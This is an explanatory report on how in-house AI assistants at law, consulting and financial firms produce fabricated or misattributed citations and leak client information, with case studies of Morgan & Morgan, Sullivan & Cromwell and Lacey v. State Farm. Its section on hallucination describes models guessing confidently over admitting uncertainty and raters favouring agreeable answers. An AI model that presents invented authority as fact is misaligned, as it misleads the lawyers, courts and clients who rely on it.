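# Safety failures of in-house AI assistants at consulting, legal and financial firms

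## What in-house AI assistants are and what firms owe their clients

An in-house assistant is an AI system that a firm builds, or configures under its own control, for its staff to use on client work. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and writes one word fragment at a time. Consultants, lawyers, bankers and auditors use these assistants to search the firm's files, summarise documents and write first drafts of memos, slides, contracts and court papers.

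Firms report that their in-house assistants are widely used. McKinsey, the consultancy, has said that 72 percent of its staff use its assistant, Lilli, in a typical month, entering more than 500,000 prompts. The bank JPMorgan Chase had opened its LLM Suite to more than 200,000 employees by 2025. These figures are probably low by now. They also measure only access and activity, not how much machine-written text ends up in work that clients pay for.

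In-house AI assistants fail in three main ways. An assistant may produce false content, most visibly a citation to a case or study that does not exist. It may expose client information to outsiders, or to colleagues who work for that client's competitor. And a client may lose money by acting on wrong advice, and someone must then cover the loss. These failures can overlap. For example, an invented case in a court filing is false content, and it may also cause the client to lose the motion.

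### One request from prompt to client

Suppose a lawyer represents a parts supplier whose biggest customer has cancelled its orders. The lawyer asks the firm's assistant whether the supplier can claim lost profits, and asks for a draft paragraph that cites legal authorities. This request is the prompt. Before the model receives it, the software puts the system prompt in front of it, which tells the assistant how to behave in every conversation, for instance to cite only documents that the search has found. The system prompt is ordinary text that makes some answers more likely, but the model can still depart from it. Anyone who can edit it can change the answers that all staff receive.

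The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents from a store and giving them to the model to answer from. The software turns the question into a search, runs it over an index of the firm's files (and perhaps a commercial database of judgments), and picks a handful of passages closest to the question in wording or meaning. It should also check permissions at this step by comparing each document's access list with the identity of the lawyer who asked.

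Firms divide their work into engagements, each one piece of work for one client; law firms call an engagement a matter. An ethical wall keeps staff on one engagement from seeing the information of another. If the permission check runs before any passage reaches the model, documents from behind the wall never enter the conversation. But if the index has lost the access lists, or the assistant searches with an administrator's rights instead of the lawyer's, the model receives passages from behind the wall and may well quote them. An instruction in the system prompt to keep secrets is a weak substitute for the permission check.

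The model now writes its draft from one long text containing the instructions, the passages and the question. The draft can include both sentences that closely follow a retrieved judgment and sentences the model has composed from patterns in its training. Both have the same confident tone and citation style, so the reader cannot tell them apart by looking.

The system then typically stores the exchange in a log, which firms keep for supervision, billing and troubleshooting. The log is also a second copy of the client's confidential material. It is often held in a database with logs from many other engagements, so an intruder who reaches it may get more than any single client file holds. An opponent in litigation may also ask for the log, and the firm will then have to argue that what its staff typed is covered by privilege, the legal protection that keeps certain communications with lawyers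 out of an opponent's hands.

Human review comes last. For a legal draft, this is mainly a cite check, in which a person or a program confirms that each cited source exists and supports the text. A partner then releases the work to the client or files it in court, and from then on it is the firm's own statement, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft.

### Whose tool it is

Press reports tend to call any AI that a firm's staff have used "the firm's AI". The phrase covers at least five arrangements, which differ in who could have prevented a failure.

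| Arrangement | Who controls instructions and access | Where client text goes |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the firm built | The firm | The firm's systems, and usually a model supplier's |
| A firm-branded layer over a commercial model | The firm, within limits that the supplier sets | The supplier's cloud, on business terms |
| A licensed professional product | The vendor, with some settings left to the firm | The vendor's systems, and often a model supplier's behind them |
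| A tool hosted by the client | The client | The client's systems |
| A public chatbot | The chatbot's operator | The operator's systems, on terms that may allow training on the text |

Few professional firms train their own large models. A firm that says it built its assistant has usually written the search, permissions and user interface, and rents the model, so the first two rows of the table differ in degree. Lilli is closer to the first row, and ChatPwC, the accounting firm PwC's chat tool on OpenAI's models, is closer to the second. Harvey, which the law firm Allen & Overy adopted in 2023, is a licensed product for legal work. In the Deloitte case in Australia, the client, a government department, hosted the tool. The New York lawyers who filed invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, which made the problem famous, had used the public ChatGPT.

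Only the first two rows of the table describe tools that are indisputably in-house assistants. A licensed product becomes one when a firm connects it to the firm's own files and sets its instructions. The table leaves out tools that individual lawyers assemble without telling anyone. A Colorado Bar Association task force calls this "shadow AI" and wants firms to keep people on staff who can evaluate such systems. Its recommendations appear in the July papers of a Colorado Supreme Court (2026) committee.

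The distinction limits what a case can prove. A citation invented by a public chatbot may be strong evidence about how a firm reviews its work, but it is not evidence about the firm's own retrieval system. If a firm has never named the tool, outsiders cannot tell which control failed.

### Why a language model invents a source

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

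In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a large corpus. The authors compare this with a simpler task: looking at a statement and deciding whether it is valid. Any text generator can double as such a judge. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. If the resulting judge is poor, the generator must make mistakes, and the authors prove how many:

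error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and the authors argue that it is small after pretraining. The middle term is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has not seen the date cannot infer it from patterns in the data. So if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every training document was correct.

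A citation to a law report is similar. It has a regular form, with party names, a volume, an abbreviation and a page, which a model learns from thousands of examples. But the model cannot work out the particular numbers from a rule. For a little-cited decision, it will probably produce a convincing but fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, study or page that does not exist.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how models are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than "I don't know", and developers who tune their models to such tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would improve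 the expected score only when the model was more than 75 percent likely to be right. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Newer models have since replaced DeepSeek-V3, but tests scored this way reward guessing in any model.

Other explanations of hallucination lead to different expectations about a cure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the statistical account beside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes a failure to answer. Kalai and colleagues use a narrower count, under which a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The narrower count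 is the useful one for a firm, since a gap in a draft takes an hour of research to fill, while a fabricated case can lead to a sanction. The same paper notes that human raters, whose judgments shape a model's later training, prefer answers that agree with them. This is a problem for a lawyer who asks for authority supporting the client's position, because that is a request for agreement. More hopefully, the paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

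Retrieval addresses the cause of fabricated citations, because a model with the judgment in front of it no longer has to recall the citation from memory. Errors can still occur. The search may miss the relevant document, and the model may then fill the gap from memory. The document store may contain a bad reference, perhaps from an earlier AI draft saved to the file. Or the model may misreport a document that it has. Kalai and colleagues call an answer that contradicts the user's prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and give the example of DeepSeek-V3 miscounting the letter D in a word that the question spelled out. The counterpart in legal or consulting work is the unsupported citation, a reference to a real source that does not say what it is cited for. It is harder to catch than a fabricated citation, because checking that the source exists does not reveal the error. Kalai and colleagues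 say their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval, but how often such tools err in practice has to be measured.

### What lawyers owe, under Opinion 512

Lawyers' duties are written down more fully than those of the other professions in this report. In the United States, each state's highest court generally sets them, mostly by adapting the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association. The ABA's ethics committee interprets those rules in formal opinions, which are not directly binding but influence state bars and courts. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the rules to generative AI.

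The committee expects a competent lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but not to become an expert. How much the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts need not always reread the whole set. This is sensible, but it relies on the test being sound, and a supplier can replace an assistant's underlying model after the firm has tested it.

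The opinion affects in-house assistants most through its confidentiality requirements. Before entering client information, a lawyer must weigh the risk that other people will see it. If the tool learns from what users type, the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information will go into it, and how others might use that information against the client; a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The committee requires consent even if only the firm's own lawyers use the tool, because information from one client's matter could resurface in an answer to a colleague on another matter, who might then pass it to a different client or file it in court. An assistant that retrieves freely from old files can cause the same leak without learning from inputs. The consent rule for self-learning tools does not cover that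 assistant, but the general duty of confidentiality still applies.

Partners and managers have a duty of supervision, which requires them to set clear policies on AI, see that lawyers and other staff are trained, and take reasonable care over outside suppliers. Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candour. They must check the AI's output, including citations, before filing anything, and must correct false statements of law or fact already made to the court. The duty of candour to courts does not apply to a report or memo that goes only to a client, but the duty of competence still does, and the lawyer must tell the client about the tool when the client asks or when its output will influence a significant decision.

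The ABA does not appear to have replaced the opinion. Walter (2026), in a September column for the ABA's own journal, *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, still treated it as the association's guidance but objected that such guidance assumes staff and committees that small practices lack. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* cites the opinion for the point that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, and the Alabama bar itself takes the view that AI creates no new ethical duties. A New York City Bar committee, however, has asked for a national framework inside the Model Rules themselves, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. One amendment that ABA committees proposed in 2026, which appears in the same Colorado Supreme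 Court papers, would add a comment that lawyers should promptly tell a current client about a material error in their work. The amendment does not mention AI, but an invented authority in advice already sent could easily qualify as such an error.

Binding change has come from the states. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) added a paragraph to the scope of the state's conduct rules, under which a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" may face discipline for a resulting violation. California went further with Senate Bill 574, a statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), it forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI or to file any paper with citations they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering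 every citation, whether it came from a machine, a paralegal or an old brief, so lawyers could not excuse themselves by saying they did not know a colleague had used AI.

The California statute also restricts putting confidential information into generative AI. Carolino lists this as a prohibition without exceptions, which would rule out most in-house assistants. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance, writing before the governor signed the bill, quotes an exception that depends on who has access to the input, so a firm's closed system may well be lawful where a consumer chatbot is not. The State Bar of California has also been revising its conduct rules. An early draft defined "reveal" to include exposing client information to an AI tool where that creates a material risk of misuse. The second round of comments on the bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related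 to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closed in August. On 31 October, the New York State Bar Association's house of delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has separate entries for conflicts of interest and for AI systems that have authority to act.

### Consultants

Management consultants have no equivalent of these rules. They need no licence to practise, and no court or bar can strike them off. Their duties to a client come mostly from the contract: the scope of work, a confidentiality clause, and a promise of reasonable skill and care, which the general law will often imply if the parties leave it out. Negligence law may add other duties. A client that wants to know whether a consultant used AI, or wants its documents kept out of the consultant's assistant, should put that in the contract, because there may be no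 other rule that requires it. Conversations with a consultant are not ordinarily privileged. Banks, brokers and auditors are more like lawyers, since regulators set standards for their work and can punish them for falling short.

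## Morgan & Morgan: eight invented cases from the firm's own tool

The clearest known case of an in-house assistant inventing law comes from Morgan & Morgan, a US personal injury firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. The firm represented the Wadsworths, a Wyoming family who sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in federal court, alleging that a defective hoverboard had set fire to their home. In January 2025 one of the firm's lawyers used its assistant, MX2.law, to add case law to a court filing. Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist. The main record is the *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025), in which Judge Kelly Rankin described the lawyers' conduct and the prompts.

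### From the upload to the withdrawal

Rudwin Ayala, the family's lead counsel, was preparing motions in limine, which ask a judge before trial to keep certain evidence or language from the jury. He uploaded his draft to MX2.law and asked it to add "Federal Case law from Wyoming setting forth requirements for motions in limine". He next asked for more case law. He then requested a paragraph, also supported by cases from Wyoming's federal court, arguing that the jury should not hear any suggestion that a discarded cigarette started the fire, and went on to make similar requests. Ayala told the court that he had never used AI in this way before and admitted that he had not checked the results.

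The invented cases fit the prompts closely. *A Major Law Firm's ChatGPT Fail* (Lat, 2025) reproduces the court's list of all nine citations. Seven of the eight fabricated ones name the federal court in Wyoming, as Ayala had asked, and the eighth names one in New York. All eight have Westlaw numbers, which a commercial database assigns to decisions, including those that never appear in a printed law report. The one real case, *United States v. Caraway*, is an appeals court decision with an ordinary volume and page number. This pattern is roughly what the statistical account of hallucination predicts for little-cited decisions, though it is unclear whether *Caraway* came from the tool or from Ayala's own draft.

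The motions went to the court on 22 January with the electronic signatures of three lawyers: Ayala; T. Michael Morgan, who headed the firm's product liability group; and Taly Goody, who worked at another firm and served as local counsel. Neither Morgan nor Goody had seen the text. Walmart's lawyers could not find the cases, and on 29 January they filed a response that said AI was the likely source. The family's lawyers did not act on it. On 6 February Judge Rankin, who had not found the cases on Westlaw or in the court's filing system, ordered the three signers to produce copies or explain under oath why he should not sanction them. They withdrew the motions the following night. On 10 February they admitted in *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, Ayala and Goody, 2025) that "our internal artificial intelligence platform" had hallucinated the cases.

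Early accounts wrongly blamed ChatGPT. Walmart's lawyers had filed a screenshot in which ChatGPT returned one of the invented cases, *Meyer v. City of Cheyenne*, when given its false Westlaw number, and Lat's headline followed them in naming ChatGPT. Judge Rankin concluded that the family's lawyers had not used it, and noted that its answer might have depended on what the defence had typed earlier in the same conversation. For the same reason, asking a chatbot whether a case exists does not verify a citation. The attribution to MX2.law rests on the account of the family's lawyers, which the judge accepted as honest. It is probably right, since a firm has little reason to blame its own product falsely.

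### Why all three signers broke Rule 11

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judges first decide whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively reasonable, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a false citation was real can still be in breach. If there was a breach, they then choose the least severe sanction that will deter and punish.

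Ayala's breach was plain. Judge Rankin followed *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court had held that a fake opinion is not existing law and cannot support an argument for changing the law. Morgan and Goody had neither written nor read the motions, but they did not claim that Ayala had signed for them without permission. Judge Rankin reasoned that if they had given him general permission to sign, they had vouched for a document without reading it. If they had given none but knew that he routinely added their names, they had let him sign for them without their review. Either would breach Rule 11, because the US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. The judge thought the question might have been closer if Morgan and Goody had made some inquiry into the motions, but they had made none.

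By this reasoning, a lawyer who signs a document can hardly blame an AI assistant for its errors, since a signer may not rely blindly even on a colleague with 15 years of experience. A second or third signature adds protection only if the signer reads the document. Even a quick read might have raised suspicion here. The invented citations gave only a court and a year, whereas a citation copied from Westlaw includes the full date, and none pointed to a particular page. Judge Rankin thought even someone who did not know about the AI could notice these signs. A newer model may well get the format right, so looking up each case is the safer check.

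### The fines and what reduced them

On 24 February 2025 Judge Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case by revoking his admission pro hac vice, which lets an out-of-state lawyer appear in a single case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. Ayala received the heaviest sanction because he had drafted the motions. In setting the amount, the judge weighed the share of invented cases in the filing, Ayala's apparent access to Westlaw, and the fact that lawyers had long known about AI hallucinations. Removing him did the family little harm, since they had at least five other lawyers and Morgan had already taken his place at the final pretrial conference.

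The judge wrote that Morgan's reliance on an experienced colleague was understandable but did not discharge his own duty. Goody was in the same position, and her role as local counsel was no defence. In the paper *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming's bar counsel, Gifford (2025), read the decision as a warning to lawyers who lend their names to out-of-state teams.

The main mitigating factor was the candour of the Wadsworths' lawyers, who admitted the problem within four days of the judge's order. The lawyers in *Mata*, who paid $5,000, and a California lawyer, who was fined $1,500, had at first misled the courts about their invented cases. The Wadsworths' lawyers also withdrew the motions, agreed to pay Walmart's costs of answering them, and introduced new safeguards at the firm. However, Judge Rankin noted that the *Mata* lawyers had lacked full access to a legal database, while Ayala and Morgan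 worked for a large national firm with presumably deep resources.

Morgan & Morgan paid no fine. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but Judge Rankin chose not to open an inquiry into either firm. He had evidence that Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala had, and its new safeguards resembled what he would otherwise have ordered. As a result, the sanctions decision did not cover how MX2.law was designed.

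The judge observed that by withdrawing the motions, the clients had also essentially lost the chance to make sound requests to exclude evidence. Malpractice law determines whether clients can recover such losses from their lawyers. According to Law360's *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc et al* (2025), the family agreed in July to end the lawsuit permanently. No public information links that outcome to the withdrawn motions.

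### What the tool contributed

Little is public about how MX2.law works. Judge Rankin said it appeared to be "an in-house database" launched by the firm. Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, told the court that the firm had introduced it to its lawyers, with training, in November 2024. That was about two months before Ayala's motions. Morgan & Morgan says on its website that it builds proprietary technology. The firm does not appear to have said publicly which language model the tool used or whether the tool could search a database of judgments.

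The eight false citations suggest that MX2.law either had no legal database to search, or searched one without finding what Ayala wanted, and the model invented cases instead. The second possibility is plausible because Ayala wrote the prompts as if suitable Wyoming decisions existed. In either case, no automatic check kept the fabricated citations out of the draft. A simple program could have looked up each Westlaw number, much as the court did, and flagged those that returned nothing, though the firm might have needed a database licence that allowed automated searches.

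The firm's name on the tool may also have made its output seem more reliable. According to Morgan, Ayala had "mistakenly thought it was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs". That mistake is easier to make about a tool provided by an employer, with training and a web address ending in ".law", than about a consumer chatbot. Lawyers are used to research services that return only real documents, and the judge called MX2.law a "database". Ayala's other filings in the case all appear to cite real decisions, which suggests that he knew how to do the research and was less careful with the new tool.

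However, the evidence for such a brand effect is weak. It comes from a supervisor's account of what a lawyer facing sanctions had told him. The lawyers in *Mata* trusted ChatGPT in much the same way, although it didn't carry a law firm's name.

### The firm's warning and the new click box

On 7 February, within a day of the judge's order, Morgan & Morgan's chief transformation officer, Yath Ithayakumar, wrote to every lawyer in the firm, warning that AI can produce plausible but invented cases, holdings and quotations. Ars Technica's *AI making up cases can get lawyers fired, scandalized law firm warns* (2025) quotes the message at length. Lawyers who used AI to find cases had to verify each one independently or risk discipline, up to dismissal. On 10 February the firm added a click box to the assistant. Lawyers must now acknowledge the limits of AI and their duty to verify its output at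 the start of each session.

Ithayakumar's message also presented the rule on verifying cases as a repeat of earlier instructions, so lawyers could evidently ask an AI tool for cases as long as they checked them. This is consistent with Morgan's declaration to the court that the firm never meant the tool to research and draft filings "without verification of legal authorities". If so, Ayala's error was to skip the check, and the firm should have expected lawyers to ask MX2.law for case law.

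Neither measure changes what the model can write. Unlike the November training, the click box reminds lawyers when they are about to use the tool. But a lawyer who sees the same notice every day may soon click through it without reading. The box also records only a promise to check the citations, not whether the lawyer did so. A stronger change would have been to link each citation to the decision itself and block or flag any that the software could not find. Morgan told the court that the firm was discussing further safeguards, but the firm has not announced a citation check of this kind. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that the firm already had an "AI Center of Excellence" to keep AI output accurate. It is not known whether that group ever tested the citations MX2.law produced.

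More recently the firm has emphasised how it is organised. It has hired a chief AI officer from Amazon, and *Yath Ithayakumar on AI* argues that a firm should ask how its organisation must change before deciding which tool to buy. That is a reasonable view of the Wyoming failure, in which two of the three signers had never received the document they signed.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, which heard the case, issued its *General Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The court reminded everyone who files there, with or without a lawyer, that Rule 11 applies to papers prepared with AI and that invented citations can bring sanctions.

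The consequences for Morgan went beyond the $1,000. In 2026 he asked to appear in a group of lawsuits against Harvard in a Massachusetts state court. The judge refused in May (Salinger, 2026, *Glenn Wilder and Others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*). Morgan had disclosed the Wyoming sanction but had not tried to show that he now read what he signed, or that he and his firm had taken steps against invented citations. He had also broken the state's rules on how to apply. Morgan then asked the judge to vacate the refusal. He said he had not thought to describe the remedial steps because nobody had opposed his request, and that he feared a "domino effect" in other courts, where he would have to report the refusal. Salinger turned him down again in June, finding a continuing pattern of inattention.

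### Whether the fault lay only with the user

Several commentators blamed the lawyers. Lat argued that such failures come from people who misuse the tools. In Reuters' *AI 'hallucinations' in court papers spell trouble for lawyers*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, said that using AI-generated citations without checking them is incompetence. Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, blamed a lack of AI literacy and pointed out that lawyers made mistakes in filings long before AI. Morgan made a similar argument in his declaration, writing that, given Ayala's experience, nobody could reasonably have foreseen a filing with no effort to check its accuracy.

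This account of Rule 11 is correct. The signer must check the citations, and a few minutes on Westlaw would have shown that all eight cases were invented. A firm can also fairly reply that no one knows how to make a language model that never invents a source, and that lawyers without a useful internal tool may turn to public chatbots, where the firm has less control over client information.

The argument is weaker as an account of why the failure happened. Morgan's claim that it was unforeseeable is hard to accept, because *Mata* had been famous since 2023 and the firm's instructions already warned lawyers to verify AI-generated cases. A lawyer using a conventional database does not normally end up with eight decisions that no court issued, although Surden is right that errors in filings are old. MX2.law made it possible to get those eight in a handful of prompts. The firm, unlike Ayala,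 could also decide whether the tool supplied citations and whether software checked them first.

The fairest reading is that Ayala was most at fault, that Morgan and Goody failed to make the second and third checks that they vouched for by signing, and that the firm released a drafting tool that was safe only if each lawyer remembered to verify its output. The firm had more than 1,000 lawyers and should have expected that one would eventually forget.

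## Sullivan & Cromwell: a filing that passed the firm's safeguards

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's oldest law firms, apologised to a New York judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Morgan & Morgan had relied mainly on training and warnings, but Sullivan & Cromwell also barred lawyers from using generative AI tools until they had finished two training modules, and it had a separate process for reviewing citations. These safeguards did not stop the errors from reaching the court. The firm has not named the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was an in-house assistant, and the case is mainly evidence about how a large firm checks its work.

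### From the motion to the apology

The bankruptcy concerns Prince Global Holdings and related companies in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). *Chapter 15 Recognition Order Modified to Limit Injunctive Relief* (Jakubowski, 2026) quotes a later ruling in which Chief Judge Martin Glenn wrote that the companies "sit atop an empire of fraud and forced labor". Sullivan & Cromwell represents the liquidators who took control of the companies under BVI court orders. On 8 April the liquidators opened a case under Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets foreign insolvency officials ask an American court for help. The next day the firm filed an emergency motion for temporary relief while the judge decided whether to recognise the BVI proceedings. The liquidators sought part of this relief ex parte, meaning before the other side had notice.

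Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented a group of Prince companies opposing the liquidators, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, heard about them on the evening of Thursday 16 April, a week after the filing. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he phoned Boies Schiller on Friday to thank the firm and apologise. He wrote to the judge on Saturday. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained hallucinations, attached a schedule of corrections and promised to file a clean version the same day. Dietderich did not identify the tool or the person who had used it. According to PYMNTS, neither he nor the firm immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

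### What the firm had to correct

Press counts of the errors vary. The *New York Times* counted around three dozen, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, while Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* put the number of corrections at roughly 40. The schedule has 42 entries, some with several changes. Of these, 21 correct the emergency motion and 21 correct five other documents in the case, in which the firm said it had found no AI-related errors.

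This table sorts the motion's 21 entries by the most serious change in each.

| Kind of error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that appears not to exist as cited | 1 | *Calderon-Cardona v. Bank of New York Mellon*, with the wrong volume, page and year |
| Misquoted statute | 1 | Words attributed to section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code |
| Wrong quotation from, or description of, a real case | 3 | A sentence attributed to *Soundview Elite* |
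| Wrong volume, page or year | 7 | *BYJU's Alpha*, cited to pages 6–7 instead of page 10 |
| Small slip in a quotation | 2 | "(i)" where the original has "(1)" |
| Wrong paragraph of the liquidators' own evidence | 1 | Paragraph 61 instead of 63 |
| Other addition to or deletion from a case citation | 6 | *Oi*, *Picard* |

Almost every case cited in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion is real, whereas the Wyoming motions cited eight cases that no court had decided. Even *Calderon-Cardona* is the name of a real appeals court decision, but the motion gives the year as 2016 instead of 2014 and cites the wrong volume. A program that only checked whether each case existed would have passed most of the motion.

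The more serious errors were in what the motion attributed to real sources. It quoted a full sentence from *Soundview Elite* about the risk that assets would disappear. The firm replaced the quotation with a paraphrase and cited a 2016 decision in place of one from 2014. It also replaced a quotation from another case, *Team Systems*, with different words from a different page. The motion quoted section 1519(b) as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", which was what the liquidators wanted, but that subsection deals with when temporary relief ends. The firm struck the claim.

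The wrong page numbers suggest how little anyone had checked. The motion gave wrong pages for *BYJU's Alpha* in four paragraphs and for another case, *Iovate*, in three. Anyone who had opened either decision at the cited page would probably have noticed, and might then have checked the rest.

Dietderich wrote that some errors seemed to come "in whole or in part from manual error", but did not say which. A person or a model could have produced most of the wrong page numbers. It is also unclear whether people or AI made the errors in the other five documents. One declaration gave the wrong subtitles for a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report on scam compounds. These may be ordinary human mistakes, as Above the Law treats them, but a plausible, wrong subtitle on a real report is also a typical model error. The firm did not explain how it had ruled out AI.

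### Where each safeguard failed

Sullivan & Cromwell described four safeguards to the judge. The first was a written policy in its manual for lawyers, which requires them to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. The second was the pair of training modules. The firm tracks and verifies their completion before it gives a lawyer access to any generative AI tool. The third was an instruction in that training to "trust nothing and verify everything"; a lawyer who fails to verify breaks firm policy. The fourth was a general process for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI had produced them.

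The training requirement may have worked as designed. If the person who used AI had completed the modules, the firm gave access to someone who then ignored the training. Otherwise, that person probably used a tool outside the firm's control, such as a public chatbot, which a training requirement for the firm's own tools cannot block. Dietderich did not tell the court which happened. Better checks on output would address the first case, and limits on outside tools would address the second.

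The written policy and the instruction to verify failed when somebody put AI output into the draft without checking it. Dietderich wrote only that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies. As the firm described them, neither rule requires lawyers to record that they checked AI output, so a partner who received the draft would have had no easy way to see that nobody had checked it.

The citation review, the last safeguard, missed both the AI errors and the manual ones. Comparing each quotation with its source would have exposed the problem, even if the reviewer did not know that AI had been used. The many mistakes in the other documents also suggest that the review was lax throughout the case.

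Above the Law offers another explanation, which is that as software automates more of the drafting, people enter the process later and edit more lightly. This is plausible, but nobody outside the firm knows how much of the motion a machine wrote, and the errors in documents supposedly free of AI need a different explanation. Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer print every case and check the draft line by line, and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. That would have caught most of these errors, but clients would have to accept the cost. One filing cannot show whether training of this kind works in general.

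Haste may have added to the problem. The firm filed the motion the day after the case opened, and it also had to prepare a petition, two other motions and two long declarations for the same case. Dietderich did not offer time pressure as an excuse. Urgency also weakens review by the opponent, the one check that worked here. If the judge had granted an order without notice based on the motion, Boies Schiller might have found the errors only afterwards.

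### How the judge responded

Judge Glenn does not appear to have sanctioned the firm or any of its lawyers. On 22 April, four days after the letter, he allowed the liquidators to seek records from US banks, according to *Prince Global Liquidators Get OK To Hunt US Bank Records* (Russ, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell remained their counsel in two opinions from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* and *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*, the second of which recognised the BVI proceedings on 11 June. Above the Law argued in April that the errors had delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks, but that is hard to establish because Prince companies were contesting the case anyway.

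A quick apology does not always prevent a fine. Richards Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm, and one of its lawyers also apologised for AI errors and asked the state's Chancery Court not to sanction them, as reported in Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

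### *Lacey v. State Farm*: an outline that neither firm checked

K&L Gates, another large law firm, also blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training on them. But in April 2025, AI errors got into one of its briefs through an email from a lawyer at another firm.

K&L Gates and a smaller firm, Ellis George, represented Jackie Lacey, who accused the insurer State Farm of handling a claim in bad faith. State Farm was withholding documents that it said were privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to manage the dispute, and he asked both sides for short briefs by 14 April. His orders and the sworn accounts of three of Lacey's lawyers are in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

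Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the deadline. He made an outline using CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers; the AI features of Westlaw Precision, a research service; and Gemini, Google's general chatbot. On 9 April he emailed the outline to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Vahedy, who drafted the brief, verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw but not those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Keech gave high-level comments and presumed a cite check would follow. Copeland's firm took responsibility for filing the brief, but Copeland assumed somebody had already checked it.

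About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the authorities persuasive, so he looked them up. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*, or a long quotation attributed to a real case, and he emailed the lawyers about both. About two hours later they sent a version that fixed those two points but left about six other AI errors. Vahedy wrote in the covering email that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Wilner did not learn that AI was involved until he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

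The lawyers then checked every citation but still missed an error. All three sworn declarations cite the same Ohio decision as better authority, but in volume 9 of the Ohio reports instead of volume 91. The lawyers had evidently worked from a shared list, which may be why the repeated checks did not catch it.

On 5 May Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", and he thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. He struck their briefs, refused the disputed discovery and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 was towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not sanction any individual, calling the affair a "collective debacle". The lawyers argued that the brief stated the law correctly even where its sources were false, which Wilner considered a weak defence. Lacey paid none of the money, but she lost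 the chance to obtain the documents through no fault of her own.

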